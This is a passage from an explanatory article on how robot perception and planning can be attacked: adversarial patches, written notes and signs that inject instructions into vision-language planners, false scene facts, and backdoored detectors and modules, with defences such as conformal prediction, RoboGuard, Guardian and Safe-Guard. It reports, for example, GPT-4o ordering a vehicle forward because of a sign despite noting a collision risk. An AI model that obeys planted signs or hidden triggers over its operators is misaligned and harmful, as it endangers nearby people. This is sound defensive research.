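The effect was small when the alteration was too faint to see. With a fast tracker called ByteTrack, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual, depending on the detector, and always finished within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 images a second. With an alteration four times as strong and a slower tracker, YOLOv10 took 13.5 times as long as usual and missed every deadline, while YOLO26 took about 5 times as long and missed 72 percent.

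Even in the worst of these tests, 99 percent of the images took at most 112 milliseconds each to process. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 11 cm in that time. That distance would matter near a mug, but the delay is much shorter than the projector attack's 2.5 seconds. The attack in these tests also requires full access to the model and the image data.

Gu and colleagues tested limiting the number of detections that reach the tracker. Keeping only the five highest-scoring detections reduced YOLO26's slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times the normal duration, but it also discarded a third of the detections on clean images. A limit of ten kept 95 percent of the clean-image detections and reduced the slowdown to 1.10.

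Sorting by score is risky for a robot that works near people. In the kitchen example, the hand has the lowest score of the four objects, so a limit of three objects would remove it even without an attack. During an attack, a few false objects with scores above 0.62 could displace the hand from a longer list. A safer rule might reserve places for hands and people, although an attacker who knew the rule could try to fill those places with false people. The robot would then probably stop, which is inconvenient but safer than overlooking the hand.

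### Would it help to drop the detector?

Replacing the detector with a vision-language-action model (VLA) would not stop pattern attacks. A VLA has no list of boxes for an attacker to empty and no duplicate filter to overload, but it computes the robot's movements from pixels, and software can adjust a pattern to change those movements.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The patch was 18 cm square and stood in the workspace, facing the camera. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 36 of 50 trials without the patch and in 6 with it. On a task with a toy tiger and two bowls, successes fell from 29 to 4.

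The attackers in this study could use information from inside the model and saw the beginning of the robot's run before they computed the patch, but they could not change the model or command the robot. Blurring or compressing the camera image hardly helped. In simulation, tasks failed in 81.0 percent of runs with no defence, 80.2 percent with blur and 79.2 percent with compression.

The real-robot test compares the patch only with an empty workspace, so part of the drop may have come from showing the robot any large, colourful print when it had never seen one. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked for this in simulation by also testing a random pattern. They computed their patch on one model, FastWAM, then used it unchanged on four others without using any information about their internals. Two of the five models are VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT and π0), and the other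 three are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The table gives the success rate in percent over 400 trials per condition.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The random pattern alone accounts for more than half of FastWAM's drop, but only 9 of the 46 points that OpenVLA-OFT lost. The computed patch therefore does much more harm than an unfamiliar print, and it also works on models that the attacker has not inspected. The random pattern's effect is also a concern, because a bright place mat might disturb such a robot without an attacker.

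The position of the patch mattered a great deal. In these tests it lay directly under an object the robot had to handle. When the researchers moved it to one of three fixed places on the table, the success rate was between 50 and 91 percent. They could also choose which object to disrupt. With the patch under the second of two objects, the robot completed only 7 of 300 runs, but in about 90 percent of the failed runs it had already handled the first object correctly. Printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot.

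These results measure unfinished tasks, and nobody stood near the arm, but the movements give some idea of the danger. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the robot's first movement after the patch appeared was mostly 30 to 60 degrees off its normal direction. If an arm travelled 10 cm at 45 degrees off course, the gripper would end up 77 mm from where it should be. In the kitchen example, the gap between the mug and the hand is less than 7 mm.

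The two studies show that robots without a separate detector are still vulnerable to these attacks. Neither study tested a robot with a separate detector on the same tasks, so they don't show which design is easier to disrupt. Removing the detector also removes its list of bounding boxes, which an engineer could inspect after a failure and a separate safety layer could use to stop the arm.

A robot could instead use a VLA to handle objects and keep a detector to watch for people. An attacker would then have to fool both to make the arm move wrongly and keep it from stopping for a person. That may be harder, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, one pattern worked on five robot models. An engineer would therefore have to test the combination before relying on it.

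## Can written signs or tampered components redirect the robot?

An adversarial patch lowers a detector's scores with a pattern that may mean nothing to a person. In attacks that do depend on meaning, someone can leave a written instruction where the robot's camera will see it, or supply a component that passes false information to the other parts.

### Which parts of a robot can read a sign?

A plain YOLO detector can't follow a written instruction because it processes letters as shapes and outputs only labelled boxes. If someone leaves a note on the kitchen table instructing the robot to throw the mugs away, the detector may label the note "book" or return nothing for it, so a planner that works from the object list never receives the words.

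The words on the note reach a planner that is a vision-language model, because such models learn to read text in images. They also reach a text-only planner if the robot's text-recognition software adds signs and labels to the object list. Either way, the note and the owner's instruction end up in the same input, and language models can't reliably tell orders from information about the scene. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this an indirect prompt injection.

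A printed word can also mislead the component that names objects, even without giving an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested this on a simulated household robot. The researchers say the robot's standard detector, DETIC, is not vulnerable to printed words, so they added CLIP to make the final choice of object, as it does in some other robots. They placed a sticker bearing the target's name on the robot's route. In 40 of 59 runs, the robot picked up the wrong object. Usually it took the sticker, but in three runs it took a knife that stood in front of the sticker.

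CLIP gave the stickers about the same scores as the real targets, so no threshold could have separated them. The robot also stored the wrong label in its map and did not recheck it before grasping. YOLO-World uses only CLIP's text encoder, so the result doesn't show that YOLO-World has the same weakness.

### Notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested written instructions on three vision-language models. They photographed plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on a real robot's table. Each model received a photograph and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. The models answered with an item, a basket and a list of steps, but the arm did not move.

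The researchers tested 20 notes and one harmless greeting with three table layouts, three versions of the command and three models. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful if the model chose what the note called for. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over the three command versions.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
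|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces the sorting rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Contradicts the command | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Claims to come from an authority | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| All 20 notes | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

The greeting never changed a model's choice, so the content of the notes mattered, not just the presence of text. The notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the owner's command stated a rule, so a more detailed command made the robot easier to redirect.

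The overall rates depend on the mix of notes, and an attacker would choose the most effective one. One note, written to look like an order from the operator, succeeded in 80 percent of trials on average across the models. It must have worked on Qwen at least about 40 percent of the time, even if it always worked on GPT-4o and Gemini. The results are also less precise than the number of trials suggests. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so repeating one combination ten times adds little new information.

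Samarakoon and colleagues split each success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of answers that mention the note × share of those that follow it.

This gives 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27 for GPT-4o, 0.521 × 0.564 = 0.29 for Gemini and 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05 for Qwen. Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but followed a smaller share of them. Qwen had the lowest rate for both. However, the models had to state their choice before explaining it, so the explanation may be a justification written afterwards. A model that did not mention a note may still have processed it.

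### Three defences and their costs

The researchers repeated the attacks against three defences. They told the model to ignore any instructions in the scene, asked the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the command, or painted over all the text in the photograph before the model received it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
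| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Text painted over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the defences reduced the models' accuracy on the sorting task, but that task did not require reading. A robot that fetches medicine or groceries has to read labels. Painting over text would make that impossible, and it could also hide part of a mug with a slogan on it. This defence works only if the software detects the text, and the researchers did not test notes designed to avoid detection.

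The added instruction adds almost no overhead, but when the command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. The second call takes extra time, and the checking model receives the same photograph, including the note.

False safety notices were among the most effective notes in the test, but a robot that ignores every sign may miss a real warning, such as a label on a hot pan. The robot therefore needs to know who wrote a sign, which a photograph seldom shows.

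### Signs for drones and vehicles

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on systems that move through larger spaces. In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

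They also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. The correct command was to stop. The table shows the percentage of photographs from the robotic vehicle's camera for which the model output a command to proceed instead.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

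In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because of the sign.

CloudTrack, another of their targets, has separate parts like the kitchen robot. Grounding DINO finds the cars in a drone's picture, and a vision-language model decides which one fits a description. When an ordinary car carried the researchers' sign, GPT-4o mistook it for the police car the drone was looking for in 91 percent of pictures that had not been used to design the sign. The detector's boxes can be correct in such a case, because the error occurs when the vision-language model interprets what is inside them.

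Text in the scene can also cause a delay. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) found in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* that printed text could make a vision-language model reason at length and take up to 4.74 times as long to answer.

### When text enters the object list

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied text that reaches the planner through the list. They used GPT-4o-mini to control simulated kitchen robots and planted text meant to make a robot break a mug and an egg. They typed the text directly into the list, which assumes perfect text recognition. A bare instruction led to 20 percent of the intended breakages, and text disguised as information about the kitchen led to 70 percent.

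The effect also spread between robots, because one call to the language model chose the actions for all of them. The second robot carried out some of the harmful actions in all five runs when the text appeared only in the first robot's list, but the first robot never did when the text appeared only in the second robot's list. The researchers attribute this difference to the order of the robots in the prompt. That may not be the full explanation, since the model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action. Giving each robot its own call reduced the spread but did not eliminate the attack.

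In 13 of 30 runs with several robots, the robots did all the damage the attacker intended and also finished their assigned job, so a record of completed tasks would not have shown the attack.

### Are newer planners harder to redirect?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, but newer models are not necessarily safer. *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of 19 models as software agents without robots, found that greater capability alone does not make a model resistant to planted text.

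Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, tested three more recent planners in three simulated environments. They compared planted text commands with false statements about the scene, such as a wrong location for an object. The table shows results as percentages of the tasks that the robot completed when nobody interfered, averaged over the three environments.

| Planner | Command changed the plan | False facts changed the plan | Command carried out | False facts carried out |
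|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5 | 99.1 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.2 | 79.1 | 17.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 34.2 | 97.0 | 12.4 | 47.8 |

GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus resisted planted commands fairly often, but false facts changed most of their plans. A false fact, like a detection error, looks normal to the planner. Instructing the planner to ignore written orders would probably not help, because a false fact contains no order.

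Fewer than half of the attacks with false facts succeeded in the end, partly because some plans involved actions that the robot could not perform. The researchers inserted the false entries into the description themselves, so the rates don't show how often an outsider could do the same. In a single demonstration, a false description that the researchers had also written by hand made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer.

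### Backdoors in a detector

A backdoor is a hidden change to a component that leaves it working normally until a particular trigger appears. Somebody must tamper with the component before the robot uses it, whereas a patch exploits weaknesses the detector already has.

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside firm to adapt Grounding DINO to its own pictures. The firm can leave the original network unchanged and add a small set of learned values that improve the detector's accuracy on those pictures but also contain a backdoor. In one version of the attack, the trigger makes the detector miss objects of a chosen class. The table shows average precision for that class on six sets of pictures.

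| Pictures | Original detector, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 78.5 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 27.5 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Aerial drone | 25.1 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 36.1 | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal | 42.7 | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.0 | 80.4 | 26.3 |

The trigger cut precision by more than half on every set except the aerial pictures. In another version, it made Grounding DINO give the attacker's label to between 75 and 100 percent of the marked objects. GLIP, an older open-vocabulary detector, gave that label to between 84 and 100 percent.

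The trigger was a small square, typically a tenth of the width and height of the object's bounding box. On the right-hand mug in the kitchen image, it would measure 10 by 10 pixels. Raj and Arora pasted it into the images digitally, so it may be less effective when seen through a real camera.

### A tampered part between planner and detector

In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put the backdoor in a separate module. Their attack, TrojanRobot, assumes the robot's owner uses a third-party service to improve the object names that the planner sends to the detector. When the trigger, an everyday object such as a certain pen, is in view, the module changes the names. For example, the planner may correctly ask for the mug, but the module changes "mug" to "bowl", so the detector correctly finds the bowl and the arm reaches for it.

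The researchers tested the attack with a UR3e robot arm on 18 everyday tasks, using four models to find the objects. They also demonstrated it on a smaller arm. In the UR3e trials, the attack succeeded 35 percent of the time when the goal was to swap two objects, 44 percent when it was to redirect the robot to an object of the attacker's choice, and 56 percent when it was to keep the robot on one object so that it did nothing useful. In simulators, the average success rates were 86 to 90 percent.

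The attacks succeeded less often with the detector OWLv2 than with Qwen-VL-Max, probably partly because the robot using OWLv2 often failed to find objects, including the ones the attacker wanted it to find. When nobody interfered, the robot completed 35 percent of its tasks with OWLv2 and 89 percent with Qwen-VL-Max. The three attacks succeeded in 17 to 33 percent of trials with OWLv2 and in 50 to 83 percent with Qwen-VL-Max.

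### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Before using a new component, an engineer normally tests it on typical pictures and tasks, which seldom contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary scenes, a test with 1,000 scenes has only about a 1 percent chance of including it (1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). Even if the test did include it, the engineer would see one missed object among many ordinary misses.

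A tampered component may even be more accurate than the original on the test, as all six backdoored detectors in the table were on clean pictures. Detectors adapted without a backdoor would have improved too, and accuracy does little to distinguish the two kinds. On the vehicle pictures, two versions that Raj and Arora adapted without a backdoor had mean average precisions of 64.0 and 66.8, and the backdoored version that changed labels scored 64.9.

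TrojanRobot is also hard to notice. The robot's success rate on normal tasks remained at 59 percent with the version that makes it stay with one object, but fell to 50 percent with the version that swaps objects. In one timed task without the trigger, the tampered robot took 10.9 seconds instead of 9.8, a difference few owners would notice. An engineer could compare the names that enter and leave the module, but a changed name would not by itself show tampering, because the module also changes names when it works properly.

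Defences that alter the image did little to stop the backdoor attack. Blanking out half of each image lowered the attack's success rate only from 79 to 63 percent, and it also lowered the detector's mean average precision from 64.9 to 43.9. Rewording the text query sometimes worked much better. Adding "a" before the class name cut the success rate to 4 percent, but using the plural left it at 71 percent. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could overcome this defence by training the backdoor with several wordings.

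### What access does an attacker need?

| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Note on the sorting table | a place in the camera's view | roughly what the robot's task is |
| CHAI sign | a place in the camera's view | the model's standing instructions, and its answers to trial signs |
| False entry in the scene description | the data that the planner receives | which objects and actions the task involves |
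| Backdoored detector | the detector during its adaptation, then the scene | the detector's internal values |
| TrojanRobot | the supply of one module, then the scene | nothing about the inside of the robot's other models |

Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, consider attacks without inside knowledge the most practical, though often less powerful than those with full access. Signs are a partial exception, since they need little access and still redirected GPT-4o in most of the vehicle tests. However, anyone in the room can see them. A backdoor can stay hidden for years, but the robot's owner must first accept a component from the attacker.

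The evidence for all these attacks comes from researchers' experiments. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), an August survey, lists where each attack was tested. One prompt injection against navigation robots, for example, had been tested only in simulation, while one backdoor had also been tried on a real robot. Real cases would be hard to recognise, because an owner who found a mug in the bin would probably suspect an ordinary detection error, especially if somebody had already removed the note or the trigger.

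## What can catch a detection error before the robot acts?

A robot that misses a hand or detects a mug that isn't there may still catch the error before its arm moves. It can look again, estimate how uncertain its labels are, check its plan against safety rules, or predict what the movement will do. Each safeguard catches some errors, but each relies on information that may contain the original mistake.

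### Looking again

*Closed-Loop Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4V* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes COME-robot, an early system that looks again whenever something goes wrong. The robot has a wheeled base, an arm and a wrist camera, and was tested in a real bedroom. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, writes the code that controls it. The robot first maps the large furniture, then the small objects on each table, and takes close-up pictures of the objects it may need. If a step fails, it retries the action in a slightly different way. If that doesn't work, it rebuilds its map of the table or drives to another position.

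COME-robot completed 13 of 20 tasks that required driving around the room and 30 of 40 tasks at a table. Code as Policies, an older system that also writes code, completed 6 of the driving tasks and 19 of the table tasks, even with COME-robot's exploration functions added.

GPT-4V also checked doubtful detections. In one case, a close-up showed that an object detected as a cup was a doll. But six false detections remained after this check, and three of them made a task fail.

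Zhi and colleagues report a 100 percent recovery rate for missed detections, based on a single attempt. Another missed detection made the task fail outright, so the robot recovered from one of the two.

The figure also covers only objects the robot was searching for. If the robot is told to move a cup and its map contains no cup, that absence is a reason to search again. A missed hand beside the cup gives no such reason, because the map still contains every object the task requires.

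A robot could instead search for hands before every movement, whether or not it expects any. A second search from the same position will probably miss the same hand if it is in a blind spot or behind a cereal box. Moving the wrist camera 20 cm to the side can help more because it changes the background, the angle and what is hidden. SAM 3's presence score can suggest whether a search is worth repeating, but it comes from the same image as the boxes, so it may miss the same hand.

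### How conformal prediction works

A robot can also look again when it is unsure of a label. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can turn the detector's raw scores into a set of possible labels with a known error rate, even though those scores are often poorly calibrated. The engineer doesn't need to know how the detector fails to use it.

With 99 calibration examples and a permitted error rate of 10 percent, it works like this:

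1. Collect 99 objects from the robot's kitchen that were not in the detector's training data, and label them by hand.
2. For each object, subtract the probability that the detector gives to the correct label from 1. If a mug gets 0.80 for "mug", its error score is 0.20.
3. Sort the 99 error scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the cutoff. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
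5. For a new object, calculate an error score for every possible label and keep all labels whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.65. The robot then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35. If the detector gives the object beside the mug 0.50 for "cloth", 0.42 for "hand" and 0.08 for "bowl", the set contains "cloth" and "hand". A cautious robot would treat the object as a hand, whereas a robot using only the most likely label would treat it as a cloth.

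If the new object comes from the same source as the other 99, the method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. This is because the new object's error score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, and the set leaves out the correct label only if that score is among the ten highest.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues call this assumption exchangeability in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025). It means the order of the examples carries no information. The assumption fails if an engineer calibrates the robot at noon and the owner uses it at dusk. It also fails if an attacker chooses what the camera sees, so the guarantee doesn't cover adversarial patches.

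The 90 percent is also an average over all objects. If nine in ten objects are mugs and one in ten is a hand, sets that contain the right label for 93 percent of the mugs and only 63 percent of the hands still meet the target (0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.90). An engineer can avoid this by calibrating separately on hands, but a useful cutoff requires at least 99 labelled hands for an error rate of 1 percent and at least 999 for 0.1 percent.

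The same method can put a margin around a box. For each calibration object, the engineer records how far the least accurate of the four edges is from its correct position. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 12 pixels, the robot widens every new box by 12 pixels on each side, which is 16 mm at the mug's distance of 0.8 m. A fixed margin is often wider than necessary, so Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to predict which boxes are likely to be inaccurate. This roughly halved the average margin while still covering about 90 percent of the boxes. In their simulated navigation tests, a similar method raised the success rate from 87.8 to 91.5 percent and reduced the extra path length from 12.2 to 4.5 percent.

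Like better calibration, none of this helps with an object that has no box.

### From one object to a whole mission

A guarantee for each object does not extend to a whole job that involves many objects. If a robot handles 20 objects and each label set has a 90 percent chance of being right, all 20 sets are right in only 12 percent of jobs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), assuming the errors are independent. If the engineer allowed an error rate of only 0.5 percent per object, the chance of any error among the 20 would be at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 percent, even if the errors were not independent. But this would require at least 199 calibration examples, and the sets would contain more labels.

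Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, calibrate on whole environments instead. Their simulated robot crosses an outdoor area and has to stay 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. It builds a map divided into cells, each with a probability for every label. Each calibration environment gets a single score:

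environment score = the largest value of 1 − p(correct label) over all measured cells, times and paths.

The score is the worst error in the environment, so a cutoff at least as high covers every measured cell. The 90 percent guarantee therefore applies to all the labels in a mission together. The researchers approximated the score with ten random paths per environment because they could not check every possible path.

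The robot then assumes the most demanding label in each cell's set. If a cell could contain a tree or a person, the robot stays 4 m away. If this leaves no route to the goal, the robot explores until new measurements rule out some of the labels.

The table compares this method with two simpler ones, using 50 calibration environments, 61 test environments and a target of 90 percent.

| How the robot uses the map | Correct label always included | Mission succeeded | Average path |
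|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most likely label as true | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Takes the map's probabilities as true | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Conformal prediction | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |

Most failures of the two simpler methods involved partly hidden objects. In one example, the map labelled a person standing among trees as a tree, so the robot using the most likely label came too close to them. The conformal set for the same cell included "person". Using these sets made the average path 47 percent longer than with the simplest method. Missions can succeed even when the map is wrong, because the error may be far from the robot's path.

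Performance dropped when the test environments differed from the calibration environments. When the number and positions of trees were random and the light was like that at dawn or dusk, every set included the correct label in only 80.3 percent of environments, well below the target. The success rate fell to 93.4 percent. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that the arrangement of the trees mattered more than the light. Rearranging the furniture in a kitchen might similarly make an old calibration unreliable.

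The guarantee also excludes objects for which the sensor returns no measurement, because their cells look like free space. It assumes that everything in the environment stays still. A person's hand can fall outside the guarantee on both counts, because it can move and the sensor can fail to measure it.

### Robots that ask for help

Some language planners use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) credits an earlier single-robot system, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), with showing how this could work. The planner receives a multiple-choice question listing the possible next actions and gives each one a confidence score. The robot keeps every action whose score is high enough, then carries out the action if only one remains or asks a person if there are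 several.

Suppose the owner says "bring me the mug" when there are two mugs on the table. The planner might give a score of 0.48 to fetching mug 1 and 0.45 to fetching mug 2. If the cutoff keeps every action that scores above 0.35, both remain, so the robot asks which mug the owner wants.

Wang, He and Kantaros extended the method to teams of robots. They score each calibration plan by the planner's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The guarantee also assumes that the robots carry out every action without error, the person gives the right answer, and the planner knows the label and location of every object.

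The last assumption is that there are no detection errors. If the hand is missing from the list, "pick up mug 2" may be the only plausible action, and the robot would then go ahead without asking. The planner's confidence shows whether the instruction and the list allow more than one plausible action, but not whether the list is correct.

Giving the planner the detector's label sets instead of single labels would solve part of this problem. The entry "cloth or hand, beside mug 2" would give the planner a reason to ask the person to move their hand. But if the detector missed the hand entirely, the planner would still have no entry for it.

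### Turning safety rules into constraints

A separate program can check the plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, RoboGuard. An engineer writes general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". While the robot works, a second language model reads these rules and the robot's world model, which lists the places and objects the robot has found and how they are connected, and turns the rules into specific constraints. If a person is standing in region 3, for example, that rule might become "never go to region 3".

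The constraints are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Ordinary software can therefore go through the plan step by step and test whether it breaks any constraint. If the plan fails, the software replaces it with one that satisfies every constraint.

The second language model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't prompt it to ignore the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. In simulation, the most effective jailbreaks made an unprotected GPT-4o planner follow 92.3 percent of harmful requests, such as to collide with a person or block an emergency exit. RoboGuard reduced the rate to 2.3 percent, or to 5.2 percent when the attacker could inspect both the constraints and the world model. It blocked none of the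 safe tasks, and it stopped every attack on a real wheeled robot.

The researchers proved that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but the proof does not cover whether the constraints are right, because a language model writes them from the world model. In one experiment, the attackers told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. The world model contained no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, a new constraint kept it from driving into them.

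The delay did no harm here, because the robot had to find the person before it could aim at them. But a robot can accidentally hit a person it hasn't found. If the kitchen robot's detector misses the hand, the hand never enters the world model, and no constraint protects it. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as a limitation.

RoboGuard therefore protects against harmful instructions much better than against false or missing facts, as do the defences against written signs.

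### Comparing the plan with a picture

A checker that receives the camera image can notice objects missing from the detector's list. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to check a robot's work this way. Before the robot starts, Guardian compares the plan with the instruction and a picture of the scene. After each step, it compares pictures taken before and after the step with a description of what should have happened. If it finds a mistake, the robot replans or tries again, up to three times.

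Because robot datasets contain few failures, the researchers created failures from successful runs. In simulation, they changed the robot's movement, for example by leaving the gripper open. With recordings of real robots, they usually kept the pictures and changed the instruction so that the recorded action no longer matched it. This gave them more than 36,000 examples, including successful ones.

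Guardian was tested on three sets of real-robot pictures that it had not been trained on. It judged 77 to 86 percent of the executed steps correctly, compared with 77 to 80 percent for GPT-4o. Two of the sets also included plans, and Guardian judged 70 and 89 percent of these correctly, compared with 67 and 85 percent for GPT-4o.

Pacaud and colleagues also tested Guardian on a robot arm that put away food, arranged fruit and stacked cups. In half of the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. The table shows how many runs succeeded in each set of 60.

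| Checker | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same vision-language model without the failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Guardian helped most when somebody disturbed the scene. In undisturbed runs, adding a checker that hadn't been trained on failures made the robot perform worse, because the checker often confused success with failure.

A check after each step comes too late to protect a hand. Guardian's plan check comes early enough, but its training covered wrong objects, wrong placements, and misordered, missing or contradictory steps. A plan to clear both mugs while someone's hand is beside one of them has none of these faults, so Guardian might well approve it even if the hand is clearly visible.

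Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics card because it writes out its reasoning before answering. A version trained on the reasoning but made to answer directly takes 0.68 seconds and is one or two percentage points less accurate. Both are fast enough to check a plan but too slow to monitor a moving hand.

### Predicting the outcome of a movement

The latest point for a check is just before each movement. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, published a system in November that predicts what a movement will do before the robot makes it. The robot uses a world action model, which predicts future images as well as choosing movements, so it isn't a modular robot with a separate detector. But the safety check, called Safe-Guard, is a small separate network that can work with other models able to predict the outcome of a movement. It works in these steps:

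1. The world action model proposes 16 commands, which take about a second to carry out.
2. It generates a picture of what each camera would show after those commands.
3. Safe-Guard receives the current and predicted pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands. It gives a risk score to each command and one to the whole movement.
4. If the highest score reaches a limit, the robot backs away instead of carrying out the commands. In simulation, it stops after three rejections in a row.

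The prediction and the check together take 32 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered correct movements, carried them out in simulators and on a real robot arm, and recorded what happened. The 25,434 examples included 7,392 hazardous ones, most of which involved collisions or falling objects.

They measured its performance with balanced accuracy:

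balanced accuracy = (share of hazards detected + share of safe movements accepted) ÷ 2.

On a test with 100 hazardous and 200 safe movements, Safe-Guard averaged 94.2 percent over three training runs. The score is the mean of the percentage of hazards detected and the percentage of safe movements accepted, so a check that accepts everything scores 50 percent. The version the researchers selected detected 94 hazards and wrongly rejected 10 safe movements, which gives (94 + 95) ÷ 2 = 94.5 percent.

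The best of ten general models, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 73.0 percent. The comparison favours Safe-Guard, which had trained on this kind of movement and also received the predicted pictures. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 72.5 to 81.0 percent when it was given those pictures along with a drawing of the gripper's path, the rules and a few examples.

On four tasks that were not in its training data, Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. In a sample of 57 hazards from these tasks, it detected 36, while GPT-6 Astra with the extra information detected 43. But GPT-6 Astra rejected 27 percent of the safe movements, compared with 9 percent for Safe-Guard. The general models with the extra information typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, so they could not check a new movement every second.

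In one group of questions, which bears directly on the kitchen example, a robot cuts a vegetable beside a person, and only the position of the person's hand differs between the safe and hazardous versions. Seven of the ten general models rejected at least 86 percent of the safe cuts, so they were evidently reacting to the knife rather than to the hand. Safe-Guard answered all 21 questions correctly, but only seven of them were hazardous, and a check that misses a third of such hazards would still have about a 6 percent chance of detecting all seven. The training data also contained only 126 examples of sharp objects near a hand or an animal.

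Across 400 simulations, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, the share fell from 29.8 to 17.3 percent. Safe-Guard did not reduce the success rate in simulation. On a real arm with staged hazards, the number of hazardous runs fell from 43 to 6 out of 60.

Safe-Guard also rejected about 5 percent of the safe movements in the simulated trials. At one movement per second, that would be about 180 unnecessary retreats per hour of continuous work, which an owner might not tolerate.

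The predicted pictures can reveal the effects of some detection errors. For example, they can show the gripper about to hit the rim of the mug because the bounding box was misplaced. But the prediction starts from the current camera images, so if a cereal box hides the hand in those images, the predicted pictures will probably not show the hand either.

### When two checks miss the same hand

A robot can use several of these checks, but the benefit depends on how often they fail together. If two checks each miss a share p of the hands, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

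share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

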